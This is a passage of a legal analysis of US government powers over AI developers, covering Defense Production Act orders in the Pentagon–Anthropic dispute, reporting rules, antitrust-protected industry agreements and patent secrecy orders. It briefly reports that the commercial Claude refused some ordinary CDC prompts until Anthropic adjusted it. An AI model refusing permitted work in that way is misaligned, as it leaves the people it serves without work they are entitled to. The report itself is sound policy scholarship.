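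One sentence in those rules may help a developer, because it forbids a supplier to impose terms different from those it used before receiving the order. Commerce presumably wanted to stop companies from exploiting the government's need, but the wording implies that the supplier's earlier terms continue. Anthropic could offer Claude with the same two restrictions as before and say that it had complied. The government would reply that the sentence restrains only suppliers, so Commerce could write new terms into the order itself.

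Much then depends on what "conditions" means. To allocate something is to divide a limited supply, so "conditions" most naturally refers to who gets a share, how much and for what purpose. On that reading, the president could reserve some of Claude's capacity for the armed forces but could not rewrite Anthropic's contract with them. eCFR's *Types of allocation orders* gives some support for a broader reading, because it lists diverting services "from one purpose to another" as an example of a permitted directive. An official could describe removing a ban on autonomous weapons as such a diversion, but the argument would be weak, since the example appears beside orders to cut production or stop using a material.

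There is little past practice to settle the question. Baker calls the allocation language "breathtaking" and notes that neither officials nor companies have had occasion to test it. In 2021 he advised the executive branch to ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to interpret it. LawAI's 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, is also cautious, saying only that Title I "purports" to authorise allocation on any terms the president thinks necessary. The regulations reserve this power as a last resort, so Hegseth would also have had to explain why he needed it three days after telling Amodei that he had plenty of other vendors.

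The Pentagon's policy case is easier to state than its statutory one. Congress, the courts and the chain of command decide what the armed forces may do, and it is odd for a supplier's contract to add further limits. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* criticises the ultimatum but treats this as a serious argument. However, a supplier's refusal to sell for certain uses doesn't change the military's legal authority, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The argument is stronger if only one developer has a model that can do the job.

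### A retrained model

An order to train the restrictions out of Claude would go furthest, though the act's text gives the government some support. The act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and Rozenshtein notes that officials could describe retraining that way. They could also argue that the power to require acceptance of orders covers anyone "capable" of the work, including a company that has the skill but has never sold the product.

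Some agencies appear to accept this broad reading. In 2021 Baker found statements on the Federal Emergency Management Agency and Department of Homeland Security websites implying that companies must accept contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. No lawyer seems to have published a full defence of that position. Baker thinks that if Congress intended such a requirement, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

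The Act's definition of services lets the government put a rating on a contract for development work, such as one with a company that builds software for the Pentagon, but that does not mean the president can make a company take on development work it has never offered. The major questions doctrine would also count against reading the definition that broadly.

A developer could also refuse the order on the ground that it does not supply the item requested. The district court found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Lawyers writing for Mondaq argue that without its trained-in safeguards, Claude would be a fundamentally different system, and nobody could predict how it would behave in high-stakes settings. If so, the Pentagon would be ordering a product that nobody has yet made or tested.

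The government's best answer to this is that Anthropic already adapts models for national security customers, as it did with Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate and optimise AI across the department. That year the commercial version of Claude also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. An official could fairly say that fitting a model to a government customer's needs is a service Anthropic performs.

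The outcome would depend on how broadly a court described that service, which the regulation does not specify. A shipyard that builds ferries performs the service of building ships, but few people would say it supplies submarines. Anthropic has adapted Claude for uses it accepts but has never offered a version for autonomous weapons. Its argument would be stronger the more the retrained model differed from Claude Gov.

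The government has little precedent for such an order. During the pandemic, Ford and General Motors, which do not normally make ventilators, worked with companies that do, and Baker describes officials as resolving such questions case by case. The carmakers did not object in principle to making ventilators. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said the government had never used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

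Even a lawful order might not produce a good model. A rated order must include a specific delivery date, and a developer cannot be sure when a new training run will produce the result the customer wants. The Pentagon would test the model before using it, as it does with other versions of Claude, but it would still depend on the skill and good faith of engineers who objected to the work and were free to resign. An order to retrain Claude would have required the government to trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, which the government argued in court, after the ultimatum failed, that it could not do.

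### The Apple cases

The nearest precedent for forcing a company to do engineering work comes from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable the protection against repeated passcode guesses on the work phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple replied that no law allowed the government to make its engineers weaken its own product. The government withdrew in March 2016 after it found another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

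A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request a month earlier, in a drug case. As Rozenshtein recounts, the judge concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". A developer could make the same argument against forced retraining, because Congress has renewed and amended the Defense Production Act for decades without stating that a company must make products outside its normal business.

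The comparison is imperfect, mainly because the FBI relied on a much weaker statute. The All Writs Act lets courts issue orders that help them exercise powers they already have, and it does not mention making companies produce things. The Defense Production Act does grant a power to compel, so Rozenshtein considers the government's legal position stronger here than the FBI's was. Courts applying the All Writs Act also consider whether an order would unreasonably burden a company, and the text of Title I contains no such test.

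The New York ruling also offers little guidance on whether a company can be ordered to create a new product. The phone in that case ran an older operating system that Apple could already bypass, so Apple would not have had to invent anything. The judge's reasoning concerned the limits of the court's power, and a judge who found that power in the Defense Production Act would still have to decide whether it covers new products.

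Baker calls the Apple litigation both "the model and the deterrent" for a dispute over AI. Companies and officials can use a lawsuit to find out how far the law reaches, preferably before an emergency. But he warns that governments tend to overreach in a crisis and that litigation can expose trade secrets. He would prefer that Congress clarify the act.

### Compelled speech

An order to retrain a model would also raise a First Amendment objection, because the amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court recognised that a platform can express itself by selecting and arranging other people's posts. Rozenshtein explains that a developer might argue that training decisions are editorial choices too, so an order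 to strip out Claude's guardrails on autonomous weapons and surveillance would force Anthropic to express values it opposes.

Anthropic has a stronger basis for this argument than many companies would, because it trains Claude to follow a set of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. To reverse that training, its staff might have to write new principles and new examples of good answers, which looks more like speech than adjusting numbers does.

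The usual reply is that a model's output is not its developer's message. An analyst who reads a summary by Claude on a classified network does not take it for Anthropic's opinion. Several justices in *Moody* doubted that the Constitution protects every kind of algorithm, and Justice Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves its judgements to an AI tool has made an expressive choice. The government could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court upheld a law that required universities to give military recruiters access to their law schools or lose federal money. The Court held that the schools were not speaking when they hosted recruiters and could still criticise the military. Anthropic would likewise remain free to condemn what the Pentagon did with Claude.

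This reply is convincing for the usage policy, which governs what customers do and expresses little about the company to anyone else. It is less convincing for retraining, and courts have not settled the question. If courts accept Mark and Scher's distinction between algorithms and weights, the government would do best to specify how the new model must perform and let the company decide how to train it.

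Anthropic's victory in August does not resolve whether model training counts as speech. The district court found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment either way. If Hegseth had issued a Defense Production Act order after the same quarrel, Anthropic could have made the same claim, and a judge could have accepted it without deciding whether training is speech. But the government would have had a better defense than it had for the designation, because an order to supply Claude is at least consistent with a real need for it.

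### What the threat achieved

Baker wrote in 2021 that having an authority available sometimes gives officials enough leverage to get what they want through consultation, without invoking it. His example was the Biden administration's work with vaccine makers, in which officials used priority ratings and persuasion and did not need the wider allocation power. Rozenshtein argued similarly that Hegseth did not have to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

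The threat to use the Defense Production Act was not credible enough to make Anthropic comply. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions in earlier negotiations, but it kept the last two after the threat. *Anthropic and the Department of War*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that before the deadline, prediction markets put the chance that Anthropic would comply at 14 percent and the chance that the government would use the Act at 23 percent.

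The threat cannot explain most of the competitors' choices either, because they had already made them. By 25 February other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work. OpenAI's case is less clear. It announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, although Altman had questioned the department's threatening approach, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). OpenAI may have taken the episode as a warning, but it also had an obvious commercial reason to replace a rival. OpenAI says its contracts still contain limits much like Anthropic's. If Hegseth wanted to establish that no supplier could set such limits, the threat did not achieve that.

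Baker's example differs from this dispute because vaccine makers shared the government's goal and mainly needed materials and coordination, while Anthropic thought that dropping the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose" of the company. Hegseth also weakened his own case by threatening a supply-chain risk designation in the same meeting. The district court later observed that using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the two sides could have parted without compulsion.

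The threat also drew political opposition, which matters because Congress has to keep renewing Title I. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, had warned that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Republicans had made a similar complaint about President Biden's much milder reporting rules. H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved seven weeks after the ultimatum, would leave a president only the word "necessary" to rely on. Courts would still defer considerably to a president's judgement, but under that wording a developer in Anthropic's position could cite Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors as evidence that he did not need the order.

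## Information demands and approved industry agreements under the Defense Production Act

Hegseth's threat against Anthropic rested on Title I of the Defense Production Act. Title VII contains two other powers that the government can use without buying anything. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets officials demand information from companies, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Section 708 (50 U.S.C. 4558) lets competitors work together on defence problems with some protection from antitrust law. The Trump administration has used it for nuclear fuel and munitions, and some lawyers have suggested using it for AI.

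### Who can demand what

Under section 705, the president can obtain information from "any person", order reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The April 2026 text of the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* requires only that these steps be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. He does not have to declare an emergency, and the company need not have a government contract. President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it most. President Trump also gave it to the health and homeland security secretaries in March 2020 for the response to COVID-19.

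Before the government demands information, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. The second condition could help developers that already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models under voluntary agreements. The center is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer could object that the department was demanding results it already had. Commerce could reply that data is not adequate when the company chooses what to share.

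The act's expiry date of 11 December 2026 applies to section 705, but the section's own wording continues the power for two years after the act expires. A developer could dispute which provision prevails.

A company that requests confidential treatment gets it unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully discloses protected information commits a crime. Under its survey rules, BIS treats every answer as confidential, whether or not the company requests it.

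Companies can be less sure who inside the government can see their answers. The section once expressly barred officials from passing information collected by the Korean War price control office to most other agencies, but Congress removed that restriction in 1992. The current text forbids disclosure but does not specify whether sharing an answer with another department counts as disclosure. The Department of Defense might therefore learn of a security weakness that a developer reports to the Department of Commerce.

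Section 705 is poorly suited to obtaining model weights. An official could use the inspection power to visit a data centre and check how a developer protects its weights, but demanding a copy would be harder to justify. If a company defies a subpoena, a court can order it to testify or produce documents. The company can keep its original records on its premises if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the government on what they contain. These procedures fit cases where officials want to learn something from the records. An official who demands weights usually wants to run the model, and a court would probably ask why administering the act required that.

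### The ordinary survey

BIS mostly uses section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. It has completed more than 60 such surveys since 1986, according to a letter it sends to companies. In a notice prepared for the Federal Register, Commerce estimates that the whole programme involves 28,000 respondents, who each take 8 to 14 hours to answer.

The company receives a letter that explains the purpose of the survey and sets a deadline. It must answer, even if it has signed a non-disclosure agreement with a customer, and BIS rejects totals where it asked for specific figures. Extensions rarely exceed two weeks. BIS may excuse a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject or has been in business for less than a year. A company that still does not answer may receive a subpoena, which a court can enforce, and wilful refusal is a crime.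 BIS publishes only aggregate results, which do not reveal individual companies' answers.

In a typical survey that began on 16 November 2026, the Department of Defense and BIS are questioning about 500 companies on additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. They want to know why qualifying printed parts for military use takes years and costs so much, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The questions cover capital spending, machine use, supplies of metal powder and software, the trade site 3DPrint.com reported in *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*. The departments plan to use the answers to set common standards, revise purchasing policy and choose investments.

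A similar survey of AI developers would be an ordinary use of the power if it covered chips, electricity, staff and suppliers. According to LawAI, as of July 2024 BIS had not assessed the AI sector since 1994.

### Biden's reporting order

Biden used section 705 much more ambitiously in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to. The companies had to report how they trained the models and kept the training secure, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

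The order set temporary thresholds, which applied until Commerce wrote its own:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, with more than 10^23 operations
- a computing cluster in one data centre that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

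A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Probably no model released by then had reached the general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation. The threshold for biology was a thousand times lower because a fairly small model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen.

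Commerce had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, described the requirement as a survey that made companies report "every time they train a new large language model". LawAI noted in its July 2024 memorandum that the department had still not published a rule or any details of what it was asking.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a sufficiently large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about training, security and red-teaming, which they would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies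 to cross the thresholds at first. The proposal would also have raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had not finalized the rule, so it never took effect.

### Whether section 705 covers safety reports

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups argued that Biden had misused the act. In their view, Congress wrote it to increase production, and he was using it to supervise and perhaps restrict a new technology. They also denied that AI presented a national emergency. That objection is weak because section 705 does not require one.

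The section's history gives the first objection some support. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he said collecting industrial data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of the Americans who owned and worked in them. Congress partly settled that question in 2003 by adding a sentence confirming the president's power to study how well American industry can meet defence needs.

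A developer could argue that the 2003 sentence describes the proper purpose of section 705, and that whether a chatbot would help a terrorist is not a question of industrial capability. The government could respond that the word "includes" in that sentence leaves room for inquiries other than studies of industrial capability.

LawAI was unconvinced by the argument that safety testing falls outside production, because such testing is part of making any sophisticated product. BIS had also asked about security before, and its 2018 study of the supply chain for the C-17 military transport aircraft included more than ten pages on manufacturers' spending on physical and cyber security. In its proposed rule, BIS similarly argued that the government needed to know whether AI models were safe and reliable because defence contractors were building them into their products.

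The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could tie reports on the security and reliability of AI models closely to defence production, because stolen model weights could give an adversary a military advantage and an unreliable model could fail inside a weapon or an intelligence system. Tests of how members of the public might misuse a chatbot are harder to connect with the Defense Production Act, unless officials rely on the parts of its definition of national defence that cover homeland security and critical infrastructure.

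LawAI was more troubled that companies had to report on an "ongoing basis", because earlier surveys recorded an industry's state at a single point in time. But the statute lets the president act "by regulation" and require people to keep records, which suggests that Congress expected some lasting duties. Companies that handle rated orders, for example, must already keep records of those transactions for at least three years, a duty that a February notice in the Federal Register (2026) traces to section 705. That duty helps Commerce enforce its priority system, however, while the reports Biden required had no comparable link to an order or purchase.

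A court might well have upheld the reporting rule, though perhaps not some of its questions about misuse by the public. The rule would not have required anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model, a requirement that would have been much harder to base on a power to gather information. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the order's revocation six months later left the issue undecided.

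### What developers must report now

As of early December 2026, no published federal rule appears to require developers to report regularly on their training runs, the security of their weights or their safety tests. The reviews under Trump's Executive Order 14409 are formally voluntary, as are the testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials were not using those agreements to block releases when the newest ones began in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Developers' defence contracts may require further reporting, and a developer that fills a rated order must keep the related records.

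Trump revoked Biden's instructions to Commerce, but section 705 remained available, so the government could change this quickly. BIS could send developers a compulsory survey without a new executive order, as it did with the additive manufacturing companies. It could ask each one to list its recent training runs and describe how it protected the weights. A single survey would avoid LawAI's concern about indefinite reporting, and BIS could repeat it later if it again established the purpose and the need for new data.

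Outsiders might not learn of such a survey. BIS treats a company's participation as exempt from freedom of information requests. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires public notice before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Fewer than ten developers train the most capable models, so a survey limited to them might not require notice. But the regulations under that act presume that a survey of most of an industry reaches at least ten, so BIS would have to explain why its survey reached fewer.

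### How competitors get antitrust protection

Section 708 is useful when companies want to cooperate but fear that antitrust law forbids it. The government cannot use it to make a developer join. The steps below come from a September 2024 copy of the section in the U.S. Code:

1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can then assign the work to a Senate-confirmed official.
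2. That official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before talking to industry about an agreement, and obtains the Attorney General's approval to do so.
3. The official must have rules in place for developing and carrying out agreements. The Attorney General has to approve those as well.
4. Companies draft the agreement at meetings chaired by the official, with the Justice Department and the FTC present. The official announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and sends both agencies a full transcript. The public may attend unless the discussion covers protected matters such as classified information or trade secrets.
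5. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
6. The Attorney General finds in writing that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved by a less anticompetitive agreement, or without one, and publishes the finding.

The agreement then lasts five years, and officials can renew it. Companies can also adopt plans of action that detail how they will carry out the agreement. A federal employee must attend the companies' meetings under the agreement. If an attack or disaster damages critical infrastructure and makes an agreement urgent, the president can personally waive the ten-day consultation and delay some of the public notices.

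The Defense Production Act gives companies acting under these agreements a defence against antitrust claims, but they must prove that their conduct fell within the approved agreement and that the government actively supervised the agreement. A company loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to break antitrust law. A Mondaq article by lawyers therefore slightly overstates the protection when it describes conduct under these agreements as generally exempt from antitrust scrutiny. The defence covers federal and state antitrust laws, but not cases brought in Europe or elsewhere abroad. No published court decision has tested how far it reaches.

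The Attorney General or the supervising official can change or end an agreement at any time, which immediately ends its antitrust protection for later conduct. Section 708 itself will not lapse on 11 December because Congress made this protection permanent (Congressional Research Service, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*).

### Nuclear fuel and munitions

In 2025 the Department of Energy set up a consortium of nuclear fuel companies. The Justice Department has approved its voluntary agreement and plans of action, which let competitors coordinate at every stage from mining and enrichment to reprocessing. The aim is to ensure the country has enough capacity to keep its reactors running.

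On 11 June 2026 Trump found that "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" might threaten national defence, and he authorised the secretary of defense to develop agreements with industry. These would let manufacturers share information about their supply chains and plan together for shortages. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for industrial policy, said the aim was to let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Trump's finding was only the first step, so it did not itself protect the companies.

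Both cases involve companies that need to produce more. No public report describes an Attorney General refusing a proposed agreement, but we can infer little from that about how one would treat a request to produce less. The sponsoring department normally works out the terms with the antitrust agencies before asking for approval, so a proposal the agencies dislike may never reach a formal decision.

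### Joint security work by AI developers

Developers have a practical reason to want this protection. Chinese companies have been training models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and have sometimes used deception to access the American services. Each developer sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, told Congress that members have discussed how to detect the problem but not how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns.

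Section 708 could probably cover an agreement to share account details, network addresses and patterns of behaviour that reveal distillation. The president could say that the agreement helps keep militarily useful models from an adversary, which fits the act's purpose fairly easily. The Attorney General would also find it easier to approve than most agreements between competitors, because sharing warnings about attackers need not affect prices or output.

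The procedure is slow, however, and security researchers may need to warn each other within hours. Developers could complete the formal steps in advance and include rapid exchanges in a plan of action, but they would still have to keep records of what they shared and let officials inspect them on reasonable notice. The section was also written for meetings, and it is unclear whether an automatic feed of suspicious accounts between companies would count as one. A developer in a dispute with the government might not want to regularly show officials its security work.

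On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides proposed a different approach in the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would protect companies that share information or help each other in good faith to address listed dangers, including distillation by China and the loss of human control over AI. Companies would not need approval for each arrangement, but they would have to tell the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. Latta had already proposed an AI antitrust exemption in June, in an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee.

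The bill would suit fast-moving security work better than section 708 does. It would give the government less control, and a company would still have to prove in court that it acted exclusively to address a covered risk. The Just Security article strongly favours the bill, but its authors advised the sponsors. Like H.R. 7688, the bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

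### An agreed slowdown

A joint pause carries much greater antitrust risk. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow or temporarily halt development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts ordinarily treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the competitors' reasons. Even if a court did consider those reasons, it might give safety little weight. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

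A developer that pauses on its own makes no agreement that could be challenged under antitrust law, but rivals can overtake it. The commitments that would make a joint pause credible, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an unlawful agreement. Felstead suggests new guidance from the antitrust agencies or a statute that requires developers to stop at set danger levels.

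In 2024 a LawAI memorandum suggested that AI developers could use section 708 to make agreements to pause, or to set how fast training runs grow in size. Together with shared safety standards, these agreements could act as a kind of voluntary licensing system. No official appears to have proposed such an agreement. In April 2026 the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, which is a narrower aim.

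The current wording gives the proposal a reasonable basis. Until 2009, agreements had to support preparedness programmes and the expansion of production beyond essential civilian needs, which a slowdown would not do. Congress replaced that requirement with a general aim to "help provide for the national defense". The section's heading still mentions expanding production capacity and supply, but courts usually give the operative text more weight.

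Approval would depend largely on what developers agreed to delay. Suppose several of them had models that could find serious software flaws, and they agreed to give the operators of power grids and hospitals 60 days to fix those flaws before releasing the models to the public. The president could link that delay to the protection of critical infrastructure, which is part of the act's definition of national defence. The Attorney General could accept that a delay by one company would not work if attackers could get the same capability from another.

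An open-ended halt to training would be more difficult. The Attorney General would have to explain why a shorter delay, better security or more testing could not achieve the same purpose. The government would also have to supervise the halt actively, with staff who could tell whether a developer was secretly training a larger model. Officials could use section 705 to demand records of computer use, but they would need the technical skill to interpret them.

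Developers would also face legal and commercial risks. A later Attorney General could withdraw the protection, forcing them to end the pause or risk a lawsuit. The agreement would not cover Chinese developers unless they chose to join, and section 708 does not let the government stop an American company that wants to keep training.

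## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. 181-188) lets the government forbid a developer's researchers to publish an invention, such as a new training method, even if the company paid for the work itself. The Act applies only to inventions in patent applications, however, and a developer can usually do without a patent. The Defense Production Act does not clearly give officials a similar power.

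### From filing to order

An inventor who wants a US patent must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. The patent office, part of the Commerce Department, normally publishes that description. Congress first let the office withhold patents during the First World War, and the 1951 Act extended the power to peacetime.

The patent office screens every application, including provisional ones that inventors file to secure an early date, for subjects on a list that the defence agencies supply. The current list is classified, according to Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (IDEA, 2026). The most recent public version dates from 1971 and includes chemical weapons, solar generators and inflatable boats. A developer therefore cannot find out whether training methods or chip designs are on the list, and the agencies could add them without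 public notice.

The next step depends on whether the government has a *property interest* in the invention, for example because it owns some of the rights. The July 2026 text of the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets a different test for each case:

- If the government has a property interest, the head of the interested agency only has to think that disclosure *might* be detrimental to national security.
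- If it has none, the commissioner of patents decides whether disclosure might be detrimental and, if so, shows the application to the defence agencies. One of them must then conclude that disclosure *would be* detrimental.

In both cases the commissioner must issue the order once an agency asks for it. The test for private inventions is stricter, but it still depends on an agency's opinion. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations and the most thorough public investigation of the programme, called the standard "subjective and absolute".

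A developer with defence contracts may not know which test applies, because research contracts often give the government a licence to use the resulting inventions, and it is unclear whether a licence counts as a property interest. A lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission raised this question with Congress in 1951, and the committee found in 1980 that nobody had answered it. If a licence counts, an agency could apply the easier test to a method a developer worked out while adapting a model for the Pentagon.

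According to the committee, the office received 107,409 applications in fiscal 1979 and showed 4,829 of them to the defence agencies, which asked for 243 secrecy orders. Of those, 200 were for applications that already had classification markings when they arrived, mostly from the government and its contractors. The other 43 covered less than 1 percent of the unmarked applications that the agencies saw.

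### What an order forbids

While an order is in force, the office will not publish the application or grant a patent, and the applicant may not disclose the invention to anyone who did not already know about it. Wilful disclosure is a crime, and the office can also treat the application as abandoned. The Act does not forbid private use of the invention, so a developer whose training method is under an order could probably keep training models with it, but might need permission to explain it to a newly hired engineer.

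The ban on disclosure alone can end a small inventor's business. David Pelton Moore, a patent attorney who had invented a rubber-based explosive, was seeking money from the United Mine Workers when he received a secrecy order in March 1956. He told the House committee that the order "totally ended" the union's interest. The government lifted the order about a year later and never told him which agency had requested it.

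Orders vary in severity. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the patent office, describes three types:

- *Type 1* controls disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export. It otherwise leaves the applicant as free as possible to use the information, and permits patent filings in certain countries.
- *Type 2* covers classified technical data, which the applicant must handle like any other classified material.
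- *Type 3*, the general secrecy order, applies where the other types do not fit. Agencies outside the Department of Defense use it.

An applicant can ask the patent office for a permit to disclose the invention to particular people, or ask it to modify or lift the order. The office passes the request to the relevant defence agency, which decides. The office expects only about 20 requests a year for disclosure or modification and five to lift an order, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. One reason may be that government agencies and their contractors hold most of the affected applications and have little reason to object.

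If the agency refuses to lift the order, the owner can appeal to the secretary of commerce. The patent office told the House committee that only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and that in each case the order ended before the secretary ruled. The office also said that an order continues even if the applicant abandons the application, which would mean that a developer could not regain its freedom to publish by withdrawing.

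An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times by determining that the national interest still requires it. In wartime or a declared national emergency, the Act extends orders automatically. President Truman's 1950 emergency kept some orders in force until 1979 without yearly review. Presidents have declared many emergencies since, but the patent office's 2025 notice still describes annual renewal as the normal rule.

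When the agency no longer objects to disclosure, the office can lift the order and grant the patent, but by then the patent may be worthless. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the government lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018 and that the office had no record of any resulting patents. AI methods can become obsolete within a year or two, so even one renewal could cost a developer most of an invention's commercial value.

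### The licence to file abroad

The Act also stops inventors from avoiding the screening by applying for a patent in another country first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence from the patent office before filing abroad, and a US application counts as a request for one. If the office has imposed no order after six months, the applicant may then file abroad.

Patent treaties generally give an inventor 12 months to file in other countries and keep the original filing date. If a secrecy order is still in force when that period ends, the inventor may permanently lose the chance of a foreign patent, even if the government later decides the invention was harmless.

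A company can also request a licence without filing in the United States. The patent office expects nearly 7,000 such requests a year, plus 144 requests for retroactive licences from applicants who filed abroad by mistake. Patent attorney Steve Hansen warns in *Your patent sucks* (2026) that an inventor who ignores the licence requirement can lose the US patent. A developer with research teams in several countries is much more likely to need this licence than to receive a secrecy order.

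### How many orders there are

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect. The table uses patent office figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* and, for 2018, the group's earlier report. "Private inventors" are those whose inventions did not come from government employment or a government contract. The patent office calls the orders on their inventions "John Doe" orders.

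| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Hansen put the total number of secrecy orders at 6,543 in February 2026 and counted 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. The patent office does not appear to have published figures for fiscal 2026.

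Nestor writes that the vast majority of orders fall on government employees and contractors. That is true of the total, but in some years private inventors received a large share of the new orders. They accounted for 49 of 121 in fiscal 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), and for about half in 2018. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 orders in 2024, a year with a sharp rise that did not involve private inventors. The reason for the rise is not clear from the published figures.

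A private inventor is still very unlikely to receive an order. Squires (2026), the patent office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025. The 18 orders on private inventors amount to roughly one for every 26,000 applications.

### The 1978 orders on encryption

The two best-known orders concerned encryption, which in the 1970s was moving from government agencies into universities and private companies. Advanced AI has likewise developed largely outside government.

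George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device with help from a National Science Foundation grant. A foundation that managed the university's patents applied to patent it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, the patent foundation and a graduate student received a secrecy order at the NSA's request. The order allowed Davida to discuss the device only with agents of the US government, and gave no reason, end date or way to appeal.

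The university's chancellor wrote to the National Science Foundation for help, and newspapers covered the story. The government lifted the order in June. The NSA's director said that if Davida had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

The order may also have been improper. In the House committee's view, when an agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request a secrecy order. The National Science Foundation had paid for Davida's work, so if its grant gave it a property interest in the invention, the NSA was not entitled by that rule to request the order.

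Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received their order the same month. They had applied to patent the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio that users could adapt for telephones, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The device spread a signal across many frequencies in a pattern that only a matching receiver could follow.

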